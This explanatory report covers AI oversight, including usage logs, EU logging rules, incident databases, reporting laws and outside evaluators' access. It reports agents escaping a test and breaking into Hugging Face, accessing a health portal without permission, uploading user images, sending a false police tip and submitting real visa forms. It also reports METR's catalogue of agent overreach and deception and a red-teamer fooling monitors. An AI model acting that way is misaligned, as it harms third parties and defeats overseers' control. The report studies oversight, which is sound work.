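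The bias can also go the other way. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know that they can. Others don't realise that anything went wrong. Some Claude users, for example, gave a thumbs-up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. An overseer can't correct for these biases without knowing how likely each kind of user is to respond. Following up with a random sample of users who did not respond would give some idea of this, but it would also bother them.

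An AI system's log leaves out most effects of the system's actions. The software firm can learn which toner orders were wrong by matching its records with the supplier's records of returns, if both use the same order number. When a system gives advice, there is often no outside record of the result to match with the log.

Some harms don't show up in any single record, however complete. Suppose that many employers use the same AI model to screen job applications, and that it passes 40% of applicants from one group and 38% of equally qualified applicants from another. Each rejection would look ordinary, and detecting the difference would take about 9,300 applicants from each group at the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. A company that receives 200 applications a year would have too few to detect it reliably.

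Someone who pooled all the employers' records might detect bias in hiring, but only if the records included each applicant's group and enough about their qualifications to make a fair comparison. Stein and colleagues use recruitment as an example of why overseers need to know how widely each system is used, since reliance on a few systems can spread the same bias across a whole industry. They recommend combining usage data with surveys of affected people and economic statistics.

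Slow changes in a person are also hard to see in the records. A user might rely on a chatbot a little more each month until they stop making decisions alone, without having any conversation that a reviewer would mark as harmful. Detecting this would require following the same people for months, which short retention and the removal of account details prevent.

### What European law requires companies to log

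The EU AI Act has three main articles on logs, all for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deploying organisation's monitoring.

The article specifies little of what a log must contain, so two companies could comply with very different logs. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

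Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, so Article 19 does not require a provider to keep copies of logs held by its customer. Neither article requires anyone to combine the separate logs into a single record.

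These three duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they set no minimum period for keeping usage logs.

Even after 2027, the Act's logging articles would not cover most of the use described so far. An agent that buys office supplies is not high-risk under the Act, and a chatbot does not become high-risk merely because millions of people confide in it. For these systems, contracts, privacy law and the companies' own policies largely determine which records are kept.

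### The case against keeping more

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Businesses share with them legal advice that is confidential by law and financial information that could move markets. An employee could misuse any stored copy, or a thief could steal it, and most of the stored data will never help anyone find a failure.

AI systems can also leak data themselves. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in 2026 that OpenAI's agents had improperly sent training and evaluation data to outside services. In 53 cases the data included images from ChatGPT users, which the agents uploaded to image-hosting sites. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI had already separated the images from their accounts and applied a privacy filter. OpenAI removed most of the material, but once data reaches another company, that company's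 retention rules may apply.

Demanding more records could also leave overseers with fewer. Anthropic acknowledged that its 30-day retention rule posed a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A bank that refuses such terms can rent a model from a company that keeps no records or run an open-weight model privately. The developer that set the terms then loses the single-request checks as well as the 30 days of records.

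Defenders of monitoring reply that there are ways to learn from usage without keeping all the data. Each method keeps the data needed for some oversight tasks but not for others.

| Method | What overseers can still do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only aggregate statistics | Count common behaviours | Rare patterns, and the chance to reread a case |
| Delete everything after a short time | Detect and investigate recent events | Events that come to light later |
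| Keep a random sample | Estimate rates | Most individual cases |
| Restrict who can read the records | Investigate flagged cases in detail | Checks by anyone without permission |

Sampling deserves more attention because it requires little data. If a company keeps a random 1% of a billion responses, it has 10 million, enough to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 20%. But the sample has only a 1% chance of including a particular response that someone complains about. It would contain about three requests from a 300-request attack, too few to reveal the pattern. Keeping every response from 1% of accounts would preserve such sequences for those accounts, but responses from the same account tend to be similar, so the estimated failure rates would be less precise.

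Secure review keeps the most detail. Under Anthropic's June policy, only a small group of approved staff can open a business customer's retained conversations, and only if the monitor has flagged possible serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Staff use tools that prevent copying, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The policy protects customers from idle curiosity, but it also stops reviewers from reading a random sample of unflagged conversations to learn what the monitor misses. An exception for a few thousand randomly chosen conversations, read by the customer's own staff where confidentiality demands it, would reduce privacy only slightly and give at least a rough bound on the number of missed cases.

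Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a form of processing that hides prompts and responses from the company while the model is working on them. If OpenAI adopted it, any monitor would have to run inside the protected system, and the monitor's verdict might be the only record left unless the customer kept a copy.

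## Can harms be counted from incident reports?

Outsiders who can't see a company's logs can still read about AI failures in public incident collections. The number of entries depends on how much harm AI systems cause, but also on who noticed a failure, who wrote about it and what the collection accepts as an incident, so it isn't a reliable count of harms.

### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Anyone can submit a published account, and editors decide whether to include it and whether it describes a new incident or one already recorded. By 2024 the database held more than 2,000 reports, and several reports could concern the same incident. Such databases rely mainly on accounts in the popular, trade and academic press, according to CSET (2025), a research centre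 at Georgetown University.

The AI Incident Database was meant mainly to help companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes, rather than to count harms. It was intended to give developers a shared record of past failures, as accident records do in aviation.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. It draws on news articles, and an AI model writes the summaries. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which AI could plausibly lead to harm.

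A count of every page in the monitor would include some political news that involves no failure. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) covers a public remark and the US export controls on two Anthropic models. According to the attached explanation, there is a credible risk of significant harm, but the article reports no actual harm. OECD's *US and UAE Launch Joint Military AI Task Force* (2026) is about a planned project with around 20 experts that, according to its explanation, has involved no harm, malfunction or misuse.

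The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the cases in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes the database easier to search, but the tracker gathers no cases of its own, so if both show a rise in some kind of harm, that is only one piece of evidence.

### Why a total is not a rate

The number of entries for a given year is roughly a product of five quantities:

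entries = use × failure rate × share noticed × share published × share accepted

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in its first year, and one in 100,000 causes harm, for a total of 1,000 harms. If 2% of them are noticed, published and accepted into an incident database, the database gains 20 entries. In the second year, the number of conversations triples and the developer halves the rate of harm, so there are 1,500 harms. Journalists have become more interested, and 4% of the harms now reach the database, which gains 60 entries. The number of entries added per year has tripled, although each conversation is half as likely to cause harm.

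Attention to AI incidents can change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The news outlet CNA reports that outside researchers then identified more incidents that they attributed to OpenAI's agents. Some of the increase in known cases that summer came from people searching for them.

Delays in detecting and reporting incidents tend to make the most recent months look safer than they were. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian health statistics portal in June. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September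 and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A count of the summer's incidents made at the end of July would have missed both.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as one incident. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did so once in May and 19 times in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A database could reasonably record this as one incident (one kind of failure), two (one for each month) or 20 (one for each application). Software that fails to match news articles about the same event can also count dozens of them as separate events.

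*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is, and its own working definition includes near misses. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", as the European Commission noted in draft guidelines (2025). The visa applications caused no reported harm, since the department processed none of them. They would count as an incident under the paper's definition if they could have caused harm, but probably not as a serious incident under the Act.

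### How many incidents are missing?

Researchers can estimate how many drug reactions go unreported because some studies have counted the reactions independently of the reports. Overseers of AI rarely have such a count.

If two groups collect incidents separately, the overlap between their collections gives a rough idea of how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose one collection has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The first collection contains 60 of the second's 150, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. The two collections together contain 290 of these, so 210 are missing from both.

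This calculation assumes that being in one collection doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Collections that depend on the same newspapers break this assumption, because they tend to include the same famous incidents and miss the same obscure ones. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate of the total too low. Comparing the MIT tracker with the AI Incident Database would be pointless, since every case in the first comes from the second. The method also can't account for failures that nobody noticed, because they can't appear in any collection.

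In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) tallied over 80 cases of agents exceeding their instructions, compared with about 30 disclosed accounts. These figures give a rough idea of the disagreement, but part of the gap may come from different counting rules. The source is also an opinion article by someone from the security industry, which sells protection against such agents.

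### METR's catalogue of misbehaving agents

A small collection of carefully described incidents can avoid some of these problems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began the list for a report on risks from the most advanced systems. By June 2026, the list contained 44 cases from three sources.

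| Source | Cases | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's capability tests of models that companies shared | 18 | The most interesting cases in a quick review of cheating |
| Public documents | 24 | Every individual case found by an AI search and described in enough detail |
| Companies taking part in METR's assessment | 2 | Companies shared them anonymously |

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use. It scored each case separately on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (overreach) and on what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions (deception).

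Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then placed each case within its tier. It rated overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

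Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The absence of such tampering is much weaker evidence about unknown cases, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue.

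The catalogue can't be used to compare companies either, because a developer that published nothing about its agents' misbehaviour would appear to have had none. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports on its models, including 13 from the report on one model, Mythos Preview. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post.

Even for METR's own tests, the number of entries in the catalogue is a poor measure of how many incidents occurred. METR's staff judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, but the catalogue includes only 18 cases from those tests. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

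### Who has to report, and how fast?

A legal duty to report incidents should produce more complete data than news coverage, as it did for driverless cars. The main rules for AI developers differ in whom they cover and how soon they require a report.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | National authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | Depends on high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
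| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers report incidents under essentially the same definition | State authorities | 72 hours | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
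| White House demand of October 2026 | AI companies report incidents involving their models | The federal government | Immediately | Reporting system in preparation |

When the European Commission published its draft guidance on Article 73, it expected the article to apply from August 2026. Companies that break the reporting rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

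For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice gives more detailed rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers who sign it agree to track and document relevant information, report serious incidents and correct their causes. These commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. The code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

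Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is normally 15 days, but 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition requires actual harm except when a model deceives its developer.

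From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives. The summary could become the first official count of serious AI incidents in the state. But the law does not require developers to report how much people used the model involved, so the count alone would not give a rate of incidents per use.

### What the US government asks for

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA lists some reporting duties that apply to companies of all kinds. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. If a model behaves alarmingly in a test but causes no breach or other harm, its developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

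Federal policy became more demanding in October 2026. On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence and three other officials. (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Days later, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the task force told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Aydogan notes that the statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement.

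*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

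The most precise definitions came a day later, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

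An event can qualify as a control incident without harming anyone outside the company. If an agent escapes its test environment but does no damage, the guidance counts that as an incident, though it would ordinarily be called a near miss. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions don't count as control incidents. An attack like EchoLeak, which made Microsoft's assistant reveal confidential data, would belong with ordinary cybersecurity incidents. To count all harmful actions by agents, overseers would have to combine both kinds of report without counting any event twice.

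Under the guidance, companies should first meet their legal reporting duties, then share further details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Those details should cover what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which system it compromised.

### Would these rules have caught the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of another company's infrastructure. The intrusion is a good test because nobody disputes that it was serious.

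Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold. This fits the text of the law, since no one has reported deaths or injuries from the intrusion. The New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force, would probably have made no difference. They shorten the reporting deadline but use nearly the same definition of a reportable incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met it yet. A state register based on this definition could be empty for a year in which agents broke into several companies.

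In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta report that the investigation had not yet settled whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion at all. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can also count, but this guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this intrusion, but that the Act may not cover future ones.

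The federal guidance did not exist in July. Its definition of a control incident seems to fit the case well, because the agents got past the limits of a test and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. But reporting under the guidance is voluntary, and the laws that require reporting have definitions that may not cover this kind of failure.

Public knowledge of AI incidents in 2026 depended more on companies' choices than on reporting rules. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy institute GovAI, observes that the public learned of that year's incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already required incident reporting by then. Voluntary disclosure worked in these cases, but nobody can tell how many companies in a similar position stayed silent.

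### Should companies report near misses?

GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that occur while developers train, test or use a model internally. The Hugging Face intrusion and the visa applications both began in tests, so a rule limited to products on the market would not have covered them. In August, OpenAI similarly asked California to extend SB 53 to training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

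Near misses also supply more data. An overseer who wants to know whether a new safeguard has halved a failure rate needs about 47 failures from before the change. Collecting that many takes almost 16 years if serious harms occur three times a year, but about six months if near misses occur 90 times a year. Comparing near misses before and after the change is useful only if they have the same causes as serious harms. For example, a safeguard might stop many clumsy attempts by an AI system to leave a test environment but fail to stop a rare skilful one.

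Companies could struggle with the volume of reports. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged about one in 1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's replies for severe misbehaviour. If a service handled a million similar tasks a day and had to report every such flag, it would file more than 600 reports daily. Many would be false alarms or repeats of the same fault, and a small government office could easily overlook an important one. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in the federal definition of a near miss adds to the problem, because a cautious lawyer could apply it to almost any odd action by an agent.

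A regulator could avoid most of this by asking for two kinds of report. Companies would describe new or severe near misses individually and send only monthly totals for familiar ones, along with the number of tasks in which they could have occurred. The task counts would give regulators the denominator that incident databases lack. Someone would still have to decide which near misses are new. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces. It also urges the state to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

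GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve has drawbacks too. Developers might have to keep a lot of data. The federal guidance calls for companies to keep model weights, intermediate versions, network logs, reasoning and actions that a safeguard blocked, as far as an investigation needs them. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident happens. Searching the data is also a large job. OpenAI's review of its past agent activity covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and AI had to select the material for people to examine.

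Very short deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened. Singapore has asked AI companies to share details immediately. OpenAI has admitted that it should have told Australia much sooner. It promised to alert those affected as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred, but did not commit to a number of days. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to hear at once. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both.

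### The risk of being candid

The details that make an incident report useful can also expose the company that writes it to legal liability. Hoefer explains that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Investigators need this information to prevent a repetition, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to show that the company was at fault. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write as little as possible. National Law Review recommends that companies, where appropriate, run investigations under a lawyer's direction so that they can keep the results confidential.

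The penalties for not reporting incidents may be too small to outweigh companies' fear of lawsuits. CNA reports that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and that its disclosure duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while a lawsuit based on a frank report could cost far more.

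GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes them, along with a deposit that developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages for taking part in good faith.

US aviation has used a limited safe harbour since the 1970s. Pilots and other staff can send confidential accounts of close calls to NASA, which does not punish anyone, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. The safe harbour does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns that report counts can't be used to infer how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

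A broad safe harbour for AI could deprive victims of compensation. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the developer should not escape liability by reporting the event first. Lawmakers could bar the report itself from court but let victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Companies would then lose less by being candid, though the report might still help opponents find evidence. It is unclear whether this would protect companies enough to change what they write, which is a good reason to run a pilot first.

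Companies can also share information with each other instead of with the government. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Even if the agreement works well, the public and most regulators would not learn what the companies tell each other.

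GovAI's remaining proposals concern what happens after a report is filed. It wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to identify whose agent was involved, checks that developers make the fixes they promise, and lessons shared across the industry. The EU's rules do not require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons, so a company can comply fully and its competitors may still repeat its mistakes.

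### What incident reports are good for

One confirmed, accurate report is enough to prove that a failure is possible, even if no one knows how many similar events occurred or how often the system was used. Before the visa applications came to light, a tester might not have thought to check what an agent would do if its practice website failed to load. Now any developer can break a practice site on purpose and see whether its own agents look for the real one.

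Collections of reports can also show what failures have in common. Hoefer suggests they could reveal which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which behaviours that look alarming in tests rarely lead to harm. The first two are realistic even with patchy data, because they concern how failures happen. The third requires knowing how often the behaviour occurs without harm, and people seldom report uneventful cases.

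Confirmed cases also set a minimum. If a database holds 30 verified cases from one year of agents breaking into outside systems, at least 30 occurred, which may be enough to justify a new rule. A fall to 20 the following year would not show that the rule worked.

To calculate a failure rate from an incident report, someone has to search the usage records for other cases of the same failure. OpenAI did part of this after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it reviewed its agents' past activity and discovered the Australian breach. The breach happened a month before the intrusion, and no one had reported it. If a company also states how many agent runs it searched and what share of known cases its search detects, an overseer can estimate how often the failure occurs.

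## How much of the data do outside overseers get to see?

A company that learns of a new kind of failure can search its own logs for more cases, but most outside overseers can't. A regulator may receive a written account, an evaluator working with the company may read internal documents in its offices, and a university researcher may have only a public collection of chats.

| Overseer | What they can obtain | What they usually lack | Who controls publication |
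|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Technical documents, further information on request, access to the model | Records that the developer never kept | The office, which must protect trade secrets |
| Evaluator inside a company | Internal documents and data, staff interviews, sometimes unreleased models | Customers' conversations | The evaluator, but the company can redact |
| Academic researcher | Public or donated chats, answers from released models | The company's logs | The researcher |
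| Member of the public | Statistics and safety reports | The records behind them | The company |

### What companies publish

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) on how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that many of these areas have been opaque for three years.

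The fall in the average score probably overstates how much disclosure declined. The 2025 edition introduced new questions about usage data and monitoring, and it scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A developer that disclosed as much as in 2024 could have received a lower score. But the finding that companies disclose little about usage and impact doesn't depend on a comparison with earlier years.

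Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the nine US companies a higher average score than the four others, and attributes the difference to disclosures about usage, measured impact and accountability. Some of the companies outside the US publish their models' weights, so they may have few usage records to disclose.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reached a more favourable verdict. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) says that Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents to assess 13 providers. Partnership on AI rated progress in sharing usage information between 2025 and 2026 as significant among the leading companies and moderate among the rest. It rated progress in reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leaders and limited among the rest.

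The two assessments are compatible because one rates improvement and the other rates total disclosure. A company can publish several new usage studies and still leave most of an outsider's questions unanswered. Neither assessment shows whether the published figures are correct.

### METR's access to four companies

METR, the nonprofit that catalogued misbehaving agents, has seen far more than the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

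METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that broad analysis and deep access let METR reach a conclusion with fewer caveats than its earlier work had.

One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a hostile AI model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could. METR therefore thinks current models, whose reasoning the monitors can read, would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider could not have learned this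 from published statistics.

The companies could influence the final report, although it did not need their approval. Until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could withdraw without public notice. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

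Silent withdrawal is the most serious of these limits. Suppose five companies join such an exercise and the one with the weakest monitoring leaves. A report on the other four could be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is. Readers could not correct for this, because they would not know anyone had left. METR itself writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

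### The redacted assessment of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. METR conducted the study between 12 August and 29 October. It concerns the company's own research rather than its customers' use of Claude, but it is still a useful test of how much an outsider who has seen a great deal can pass on.

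METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

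METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Most of the METR staff on the project had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

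### What can a reader conclude from it?

Anthropic could remove evidence but could not change METR's conclusions, so readers at least know what a group with deep access came to believe. There is also some evidence that METR did not simply adopt the company's view. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

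METR had to read both versions before it could say that the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised the February edition of the risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, for not adequately supporting its conclusion.

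Readers can check part of the argument against published scores. A combined score across many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well. The published scores are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration, and METR's confidence in a larger effect must come partly from evidence that readers can't see.

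Company data also changed the interpretation of the public record. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is harder to defend once the unreleased models are included.

METR was allowed to disclose where its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions are hardest to check. One is that no obvious bottleneck will stop progress from accelerating further in the next year. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind this conclusion. METR's view of the bottlenecks also changed several times as it received more detail, which is a reason for extra caution.

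How much a redacted METR report should persuade a reader depends on how often METR would reach the same conclusion if it were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the pace has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. The report should raise that reader's estimate to 80%. A more sceptical reader, who accepts the other figures but thinks METR would report a doubling 60% of the time even if it had not happened, should move only to 57%. Examining the evidence might settle some of their disagreement, but because it is redacted, they can only argue about METR's judgement.

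Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

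In October 2026, while METR was still working on this assessment, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement giving METR employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

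METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. It can study how Anthropic monitors its systems, but it can't read a random sample of customers' conversations to find out how often Claude fails them. Most of Anthropic's own staff can't freely read business customers' conversations either, so this restriction mainly protects customers.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier would receive more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

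Anthropic compares METR to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR takes no payment from the companies, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that they give it free access to models. METR also needs their goodwill, which it admits affected how hard it resisted redactions in its pilot with the four companies.

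There are also few people who can do this work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If several developers offered deep access at once, a shortage of qualified evaluators could limit oversight more than a lack of access.

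### Research without company data

Academic researchers have built their own collections of conversations. To create WildChat, they offered free use of ChatGPT's models through a website and asked users to agree to have their chats published. The 2024 release has about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 internet addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection of a million conversations between 25 models and users at about 210,000 addresses. The conversations were gathered between April and August 2023 from websites where people could try out and compare language models.

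These collections are large enough for many purposes. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% if the conversations were independent. The larger problem is that the people whose conversations were collected are not typical users.

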